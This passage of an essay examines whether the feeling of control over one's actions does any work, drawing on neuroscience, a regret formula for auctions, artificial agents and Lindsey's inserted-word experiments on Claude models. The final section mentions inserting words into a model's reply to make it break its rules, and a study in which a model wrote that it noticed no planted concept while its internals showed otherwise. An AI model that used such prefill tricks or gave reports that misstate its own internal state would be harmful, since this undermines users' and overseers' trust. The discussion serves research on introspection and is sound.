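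The surgeon's current caused the movements that the patients denied making. The patients had not selected these movements, so they are not examples of selecting an action without a sense of agency. They show only that a person's body can move without the person being aware of it. This is still puzzling, because people normally notice when someone else moves their limbs. Carota and colleagues mention evidence that the premotor cortex compares expected with actual sensations, so the current may have disrupted the process that would have revealed the movement.

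The false movements, by contrast, show that the feeling of acting does not require an action. Some people paralysed by a stroke give similar evidence. Carota and colleagues quote a doctor's conversation with a patient who insisted that she was clapping while she moved only her right hand. *Free will debates* also questions the stimulated intentions, because nobody tested whether patients could tell them from their own. If they could, the current may have produced a strange sensation that "wanting to move" describes only roughly.

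Damage to the parietal cortex gives a better test, because the patient still selects the movement. In a version of Libet's task, healthy people reported first wanting to move 239 ms before they pressed a button, while patients with parietal damage reported it only about 50 ms before. Muscles can become active 110 to 120 ms before a button registers a press, so Carota and colleagues estimate that the patients first felt the wish 60 to 70 ms after their muscles became active. The patients still pressed when they liked. The doubts about Libet's clock and about earlier decisions apply here too, but if the estimate is right, the felt wish came too late to start the movement.

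### Why people who lose the feeling often act worse

Most of these patients have other problems with action. An anarchic hand is hard to stop, patients with delusions of control miss errors in movements they cannot see, and patients with parietal damage misjudge how long an imagined movement will take. Performance tends to suffer when people lose the feeling of control, which may suggest that the feeling is useful.

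The by-product claim allows for this, because a single injury can cause both losses. Pizzolla and colleagues review evidence that the front part of the supplementary motor area helps people select actions and hold them back. Stimulating it through the skull also changes intentional binding. Its activity is altered in functional movement disorder, in which patients often feel that their symptoms are involuntary, and in Tourette syndrome, in which tics can feel only partly voluntary.

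*Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes an experiment that rotated the visible path of healthy people's movements by 20 degrees, which they did not notice, or by 60 degrees, which they did. Both rotations changed how they moved, but when the rotation stopped halfway through a movement, only the larger one still affected the rest of it. The correction may have lasted longer because people were aware of the larger rotation, or just because that rotation was three times as large.

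Researchers can remove that difference in size by having a device push on people's hands with a force that reaches the same level either suddenly or in small steps. People notice the sudden push because it makes them miss their targets, but they adapt to the gradual one without noticing. Nicole Malfait and David Ostry found that only people who had adapted to the sudden push could then use what they had learned with the other arm. This suggests, though not conclusively, that noticing a disturbance helps people apply a correction more widely. The sudden push also caused larger errors, and the brain may learn from these whether or not the person is aware of them. In both experiments, people noticed a disturbance, which is closer to feeling a loss of control than to feeling in control.

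### Watching for one's own blinks

Blinks are convenient for studying awareness because people can make nearly the same movement with or without attending to it. *Distinguishing intentional from nonintentional actions through eeg and kinematic markers* points out that spontaneous blinks need no external trigger, which makes them a better comparison for intentional blinks than reflexes. It found a slow build-up like the readiness potential before intentional blinks but not before spontaneous ones.

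Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Obligatory Co-opting of Motor Control by Awareness*, added a condition in which people blinked naturally but reported each blink. In two experiments with 24 people each, video analysis showed that reported blinks differed in form from spontaneous blinks, but not detectably from voluntary ones. The effect persisted across repeated sessions and despite instructions and incentives to blink spontaneously. In two further experiments, part of the readiness potential appeared before both reported and voluntary blinks but not before spontaneous ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that people cannot passively observe their own blinking, because becoming aware of a coming blink brings it under voluntary control.

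If this is right, awareness of a movement changes how the brain produces it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that awareness is only a by-product. But people in the reporting condition also had to watch for each blink, remember the instruction and prepare a report, and any of these could have changed the blink or added to the brain signal. Watching for an urge to move may have altered the movements of Libet's students in a similar way. The earlier blink study also found that electrical recordings of the eye did not consistently distinguish intentional from spontaneous blinks, so the difference in form may depend on how researchers measure it.

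Spontaneous blinks don't require awareness. Xie and colleagues examined what awareness adds when it is present, and they measured awareness of blinking rather than a feeling of control over it.

### Which of the four claims survives

People can select an action without feeling in control of it. The strongest evidence is the anarchic hand. The patient reports the lack of control while the hand is acting, which rules out forgetting, and no outside force moves the hand. In patients whose brain hemispheres are disconnected, the hemisphere controlling the hand might feel in control but be unable to speak. This explanation is much less plausible when the connecting fibres are intact, and it does not account for the patients who chose joystick directions while feeling that an outside force was moving them.

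The second claim, that people need the feeling only to compare consequences, is harder to refute. An anarchic hand seems to respond to objects without weighing anything, the joystick directions had no consequences to compare, and the players' moves may have been habits. Hypnosis and depersonalisation are closer to counterexamples, since people in those states can act flexibly, but neither clearly abolishes the feeling. The claim has no clear counterexample, but it also has little positive support, because none of these people lacked only the feeling and failed to compare options as a result.

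The third and fourth claims fit the evidence better. If the feeling of control is useful but dispensable, people who lose it should keep acting, but somewhat less flexibly or accurately, and they often do. If the feeling is a by-product, the same pattern should appear whenever an injury damages the process that produces both the feeling and the action. The experiments with pushes and blinks suggest that awareness is useful, but they do not test whether a feeling of control adds anything to a brain that already has the information.

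## Whether it matters that the estimate of control is felt

Skilled typists slow down briefly after making a mistake. In an experiment that Frith and Metzinger (2016) describe in *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, the experimenters inserted extra errors into the typists' work. The typists slowed down only after their own errors, so their brains had correctly distinguished the two kinds, yet their reports showed that they were unaware of any difference. In another experiment, people on a treadmill were told to change their pace when they noticed that the treadmill was responding differently. They changed it correctly about six seconds before they reported noticing anything.

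The brain can therefore estimate authorship or control and act on that estimate without the person being aware of it. The woman in the cold office might estimate her control over the thermostat in this way. It is less obvious what she would gain by also feeling in control.

### Is there a distinct feeling to explain?

The philosopher Thor Grünbaum doubts that the feeling of agency exists in the form many researchers assume. In a 2015 critique, he compared two hypotheses about the comparator, the mechanism that checks movements against predictions. The first is that it produces a distinctive feeling of agency. The second is that it works largely unconsciously and produces no distinctive feeling. An experimental result supports the first hypothesis only if the result is more likely if that hypothesis is true than if the second is, and Grünbaum argued that researchers had not shown this for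 the results they usually cite.

Suppose a cursor lags behind a participant's hand and she gives a low rating of control. She may have lost a feeling of agency, or she may simply have seen the lag and concluded that something was wrong. Both hypotheses predict a low rating, so the rating does not help decide between them.

Other researchers partly agree. Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, quotes Metzinger's description of the experience of volition as "thin and evasive", and suggests that when an action goes well, people are aware only of what they intended and what resulted. People with depersonalisation or delusions of control report that something is missing or wrong, but they may be noticing a new feeling of strangeness rather than the loss of a feeling of control, just as a driver can notice a rattle without having felt its absence before.

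Grünbaum's criticism concerns a feeling that the comparator is said to produce during movement. It does not address whether people have a sense of choosing between putting on a jumper and adjusting the thermostat. Even if he is right, people usually know consciously that they are acting, and this knowledge may still be useful.

### A mark on one's own actions

Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation treats the feeling of will as an inference, but he still thought the feeling, which he called an emotion of authorship, was useful. In his view, it helps a person tell a light she switched on from one that came on by itself, and remember later which was which. Over time she learns from it what she can and cannot do, and she can feel pride or guilt about the right things.

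Wegner compared the feeling to a ship's compass, which does not turn the ship but can lead a pilot who reads it to change course. On this view, the feeling is more than a by-product because it can influence later actions, though it does not help cause the action it accompanies. Wegner considered it only a "rough-and-ready guide" to what had caused an action.

A computer can record which user made each change to a file, so keeping track of authorship does not require an emotion. Wegner argued that people feel authorship because a bodily feeling ties an action to the self more memorably than a thought would. This is plausible, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether people could recognise the feeling of doing something by its quality alone.

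If the feeling records authorship, it should depend on who acted, not on whether the result was pleasant. But *Effects of emotional valence on sense of agency require a predictive model* reports that people feel less agency over actions when they expect a bad outcome, and suggests that this may give them some emotional distance from what they are doing. By contrast, Frith cites a study in which intentional binding was stronger when an action had moral consequences than when it had only economic ones. A feeling that varies in this way resembles an emotion, as Wegner said, but it is a poor record of authorship, because someone who knowingly causes harm is as much the author of that outcome as someone who knowingly does good.

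### Regret, responsibility and life in groups

Frith and Metzinger accept that the experience of agency seems to come too late to affect the action it accompanies. They think the experience matters because it makes regret possible. A person who regrets something believes she did it and could have done otherwise. For example, a woman is disappointed if her boiler breaks down, but she may feel regret if she turned the dial the wrong way. People also report more regret over a choice they made alone than over one made as part of a majority of eight.

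People try to avoid regret, so anticipating it can change their choices. Frith's main example is an auction experiment in which people bid more when they knew they would learn the winning bid if they lost. He concludes that the experience of agency is "not a mere epiphenomenon", that is, not just a by-product with no effects.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that an item is worth $100 to a bidder, who pays her own bid, b, if she wins. Her only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from $0 to $100. She wins with probability b/100 and then gains 100 − b. If she loses to a bid of $70, she will learn that she could have gained almost $30 by bidding slightly more than $70. Let r be how much she minds each dollar of missed gain, compared with losing a dollar. Averaging over the bids that would beat hers gives:

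```
value of bidding b = b·(100 − b)/100 − r·(100 − b)²/200

best bid = 100·(1 + r)/(2 + r)
```

Her best bid is $50 if she feels no regret (r = 0) and $60 if r is 0.5. In this example, expecting regret raises her bid and lowers her expected gain from $25 to $24.

A bidding program could use the same formula with r set to 0.5, and would also bid $60. The auction results therefore show that people take account of possible regret, but not that the calculation requires a feeling. A defender of Frith could reply that in people, r is above zero because regret hurts, whereas a programmer has to give the program a reason to avoid regret. On this view, people give weight to missed opportunities through feeling, and other systems could do it differently.

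Frith and Metzinger extend the argument to groups. In economic games, cooperation breaks down when players cannot punish those who take without contributing. Players punish people they think acted deliberately, but not people they know were following the experimenter's instructions. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* likewise describes responsibility as one of the main social functions of the sense of agency. According to Frith and Metzinger, through regret people punish themselves for harming the group and so try not to do it again.

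The games show that players care whether other people acted deliberately, which they can judge without any feeling of agency of their own. Frith himself describes a society that relies much less on such judgements, the Mopan Maya of Central America, who punish an accident as severely as a deliberate act with the same result. Frith and Metzinger also rely on the early experiments that weakened people's belief in free will, several of which failed to replicate.

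Their most ambitious argument is that an unconscious copy of a person would lack the motivation that comes from regret. They claim that only conscious experience presents some things as real and happening now, and others as merely possible. Someone who regrets an action experiences the damage as a fact and herself as its cause, so she cannot distance herself from it.

But a chess program already keeps the actual position separate from the positions it is only considering. It can do this with a label, and without knowing that it has choices, as McCarthy pointed out. A program could also give a large negative weight to harm it had caused. Frith and Metzinger may be right that consciousness performs these functions in people, but they do not show that an unconscious system would fail to perform them.

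### Making the estimate available for report and planning

Perhaps a conscious estimate is useful because a person can apply it to many purposes. If the woman knows the dial has little effect, she can tell a colleague, plan to bring a thicker jumper tomorrow or ask someone to repair the thermostat. An estimate that only slows her hand after an error doesn't help her do any of these. In Karsh's experiment, some students could say which combinations of colour and key had worked, and they favoured those combinations much more strongly than the other students did.

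Sharing estimates can also improve them. Frith and Metzinger describe experiments in which two people judged separately whether they had seen a faint signal, then discussed any disagreement. If the two were about equally good at the task, their joint decisions were better than those of the more skilful partner alone. To get this benefit, they had to tell each other how confident they were. Two people trying to work out whether a thermostat does anything might benefit in the same way.

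These results show that it is useful to have information in a form one can report. They don't show whether the information must also feel like something. Frith and Metzinger discuss the theory that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain, and they ask why such access should involve subjective experience. The same doubt applies to their own example, because two computer programs could also reach better joint decisions by exchanging numerical confidence ratings.

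Frith thinks the connection with report is closer than this, because talking about actions helps to create the experience of agency. He cites a study in which experimenters increased binding by encouraging people to think of themselves as the cause of a tone that followed an involuntary movement. He also points out that children cannot reliably tell a voluntary leg movement from a knee-jerk reflex until about age five, and that regret seems to develop at around nine.

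Frith infers that other animals have no experience of agency, although they have some of the signals that people base theirs on. Mice, for example, prefer pressing a lever that moves to pressing one that doesn't. The evidence for this inference is thin, since a two-year-old might feel in control long before she can explain what a reflex is. But if Frith is right, that counts against the claim that selecting actions requires the feeling, because mice and toddlers would then be choosing between actions and learning from the results without it.

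### The feeling as a by-product

In 1874 the biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. According to the by-product claim, the feeling of control likewise has no influence on the selection of actions.

Taken strictly, the comparison implies that the feeling has no effects at all, even on what people say. The woman would report feeling in control in exactly the same words if she felt nothing, and no rating in any experiment would be evidence of a feeling rather than of the brain activity behind it. A more moderate version avoids this problem by allowing that the feeling leads people to talk about it, while still holding that it contributes nothing to selecting an action, monitoring it or learning from the result.

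Frith and Metzinger assume the opposite, that consciousness would not have evolved and lasted unless it gave some advantage. But by-products can last too. Hearts evolved because they pump blood, and the sound they make has lasted just as long, though it doesn't help them pump.

The typists and the treadmill walkers fit the moderate version, because their estimates worked without awareness. But both groups did practised tasks that needed only quick adjustments, so the results don't show that awareness is useless for planning or for explaining oneself. Since nobody knows how to remove only the feeling from a person, artificial agents offer an indirect test. A programmer can build the estimate into an agent and observe its effects, though it is doubtful whether the agent feels anything.

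### An agent that changes strategy when its control drops

Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, built an agent that plays a simple video game. A spaceship descends at a fixed speed, and the agent steers it left or right to avoid obstacles and the edges of the course. The ship drifts sideways in some places. Coloured borders mark some of these, while in others the drift is random or comes without warning.

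The agent has two layers. The lower one steers, predicts the result of each movement and corrects for drift. The upper one uses the obstacles and the coloured borders to choose where to steer. Each layer keeps a number that Kahl and colleagues call its sense of control, which in the terms used here is a control estimate:

```
low  ← low + K·(match − low)

high ← high + 0.1   if low is above high
high ← high − 0.1   if low is more than 0.1 below high
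```

"Match" is a score that is high when the ship moves as intended and low otherwise. K determines how quickly the lower estimate responds to new evidence. The upper estimate changes at most once every 50 ms, so it is less easily disturbed. If it falls below a threshold, the agent picks another strategy from its list and waits 300 ms before judging the new one. If the agent runs out of strategies, it starts the list again.

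Suppose that both estimates start at 0.8, K is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. A hidden drift then cuts the match to 0.2. If we assume for simplicity that both layers update every 50 ms, the estimates change as follows:

| Time since the drift began | Match | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100 ms | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 150 ms | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
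| 200 ms | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The agent changes strategy after 200 ms. If the match had returned to 0.8 after the first 50 ms, the upper estimate would have stopped falling at 0.7 and the agent would have kept its strategy. The agent therefore changes strategy only when a disturbance lasts.

Kahl and colleagues ran 60 simulations, testing ten versions of the agent in six situations each. Nine versions combined three values of K with three thresholds, and the tenth had only the lower layer. Both estimates tended to be higher after a change of strategy than before it. A higher threshold produced more changes and higher estimates, but not fewer crashes. The agent crashed least when K was 0.5, which gave the two layers equal influence.

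The estimate could have risen after changes of strategy even if the changes did not help. The agent changes strategy when its estimate is low, and a fluctuating number usually rises from a low point whatever the agent does. Showing that the changes helped would have required comparing them with moments when the estimate was equally low but the agent kept its strategy. The estimate also measures only whether the ship goes where the agent steers it, so it can be high while the agent is steering into an obstacle.

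Even so, the agent performs many of the functions that a feeling of control might seem to serve. It monitors its own performance, distinguishes a passing problem from a lasting one and gives up on a strategy that isn't working. It does this with a few lines of arithmetic, and Kahl and colleagues say that they are not modelling subjective experience. None of these functions therefore requires a feeling, unless that arithmetic is enough to produce one.

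### Could uncertainty about one's needs feel like free choice?

Some researchers think the right kind of computation would involve a feeling. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) present a case study of an agent they are developing, which must keep three different needs satisfied to "survive" in a simulated world. It cannot observe its body or surroundings directly, so it infers from limited sensory signals what it needs most and what would help, and acts on that inference.

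The team believes that feelings evolved for situations in which automatic responses fail. An animal in a burning building cannot restore its oxygen just by breathing as usual. If it can register whether things are getting better or worse, it can try something else before it dies. Solms and colleagues argue that such a state is already a feeling in a basic sense, for three reasons:

- It is good or bad for the animal itself, not for the world in general.
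- It has a particular quality. Overheating at 8 out of 10 and suffocation at 8 out of 10 don't add up to a total need of 16 out of 20, because relieving one leaves the other as dangerous as before.
- It is selective. The animal feels the need that currently demands a decision, while automatic processes deal with the rest.

Solms and colleagues build on this account to explain the feeling of free choice. The agent's program is deterministic, but the agent does not know the true state of its body or its world, so it is uncertain which action will meet its most pressing need. It makes an inference, acts, and becomes more or less confident depending on the results. Solms and colleagues argue that, for the agent, this could amount to an experience of choosing and being in control. If it had complete knowledge of itself and the world, it would "just see things ticking along deterministically" and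 would not have this feeling.

They also propose a test. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which meet no nutritional need, and many scientists take this as a sign that the fish like the effect. The team predicts that its agent would likewise return to a place with signals that used to mean its needs were being met, even after those signals became misleading. They report no results from this test. They also concede that passing it would not be enough, because a simple machine with a faulty sensor could pass too, and they say that what matters is the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

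An obvious objection is that uncertainty need not be felt. A weather program can give rain a probability of 60% without feeling unsure. Solms and colleagues can reply that the program has nothing at stake, whereas their agent's survival depends on its guesses. But having something at stake explains why uncertainty should influence what the agent does, not why it should feel like anything. Keeping needs separate doesn't settle the matter either. The team compares needs to height and weight, which differ in kind, not just amount, but a spreadsheet can keep heights and weights in separate columns without experiencing the difference.

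A detail that Solms and colleagues give in a footnote makes the objection stronger. In the current version, the agent does not observe its own uncertainty or adjust its behaviour by representing it. Its beliefs are more or less spread out, and this affects what it does next. It is hard to see how an agent could feel free because of an uncertainty that it does not represent.

Solms and colleagues also argue against the by-product view. If two people's experiences of red and green were swapped, their behaviour need not change, but someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would seek out injuries and soon die. They conclude that feelings must affect what people do. A supporter of the by-product view would answer that the underlying brain states drive the behaviour, so swapping only the accompanying feelings would not change it. Solms and colleagues concede that their argument shows at most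 that if a state such as pain is conscious, there are limits on what it can feel like.

Their account of choice is more convincing without the claim about feeling. It explains why a deterministic agent with limited knowledge could treat several actions as open, much as Kapitan and Lloyd explained this for people. The claim that the agent also feels free relies on a disputed inference from uncertainty to experience.

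### A language model that disowned inserted words

Large language models, unlike these agents, can answer questions about what they meant to do. In an experiment that the AI company Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether such answers depend on anything that happened inside the model earlier. He used several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. The procedure was as follows:

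1. The experimenters showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind.
2. They did not let it answer freely. They inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply.
3. They asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.
4. They repeated the test with one change. While the model was processing the original sentence, they added a pattern of internal activity associated with bread. They had obtained such patterns by recording the model's activity when a prompt concerned a particular concept.

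When the matching concept was planted, the model more often accepted the word as intended. It sometimes even made up a reason for having thought of bread, much as people in choice-blindness experiments explain choices they did not make.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and several controls. In one, he planted an unrelated concept to check that the effect did not come from just any interference. Planting the right concept *after* the inserted word did not have a similar effect, so the timing mattered. The model could still copy out the original sentence, which means the planted activity had not simply overwritten what it had read. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in many of the others.

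So the model's answer depended partly on its internal activity before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets this as checking the word against an earlier intention. The pattern resembles the "I Spy" experiment, in which people more readily claimed a stop as their own if they had heard the matching word shortly beforehand. It also resembles a comparator, since a match between earlier activity and the output leads to a claim of authorship.

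However, the earlier activity may not have been an intention. The planted pattern might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, and the model might then have judged "bread" a natural reply. The model's ability to copy the sentence does not rule this out, because someone can repeat a sentence word for word and still misunderstand its subject. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between working out from scratch what the model would have said and consulting a stored plan.

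Such an estimate of authorship is useful in practice. People sometimes insert words into a model's reply to get it to break its rules, and a model that can recognise that it didn't write those words is better able to change course.

The follow-ups have concentrated on another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms. The model used different circuits to detect a planted concept and to identify it. They also found that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

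*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the test on open-source models. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of introspection remained after the controls. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's internal probabilities could reflect a planted concept even when the model wrote that it hadn't noticed one. The paper also mentions a study in which models could not reliably distinguish interference with their internal activity from comparable changes to the text they were reading. These models may have detected that something was odd without detecting that the oddity was in their own activity.

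None of this retests the experiment with inserted words, so the evidence that a model uses its earlier activity to judge authorship still comes mainly from Lindsey's study. If that evidence holds up, an artificial system can compute whether an output was its own, use the result, and be led to misjudge this in much the same way as a person.

Lindsey leaves aside whether the models have subjective experience. The usual evidence that people feel agency is that they say so. But a language model has learned from human writing in which people say they did something on purpose or by accident, so it could produce the same words without feeling anything. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend partly on its own earlier states, so they are not only imitation. This doesn't show that the model feels agency, because the typists' fingers also responded correctly to whose error it was, even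 though the typists felt no difference.
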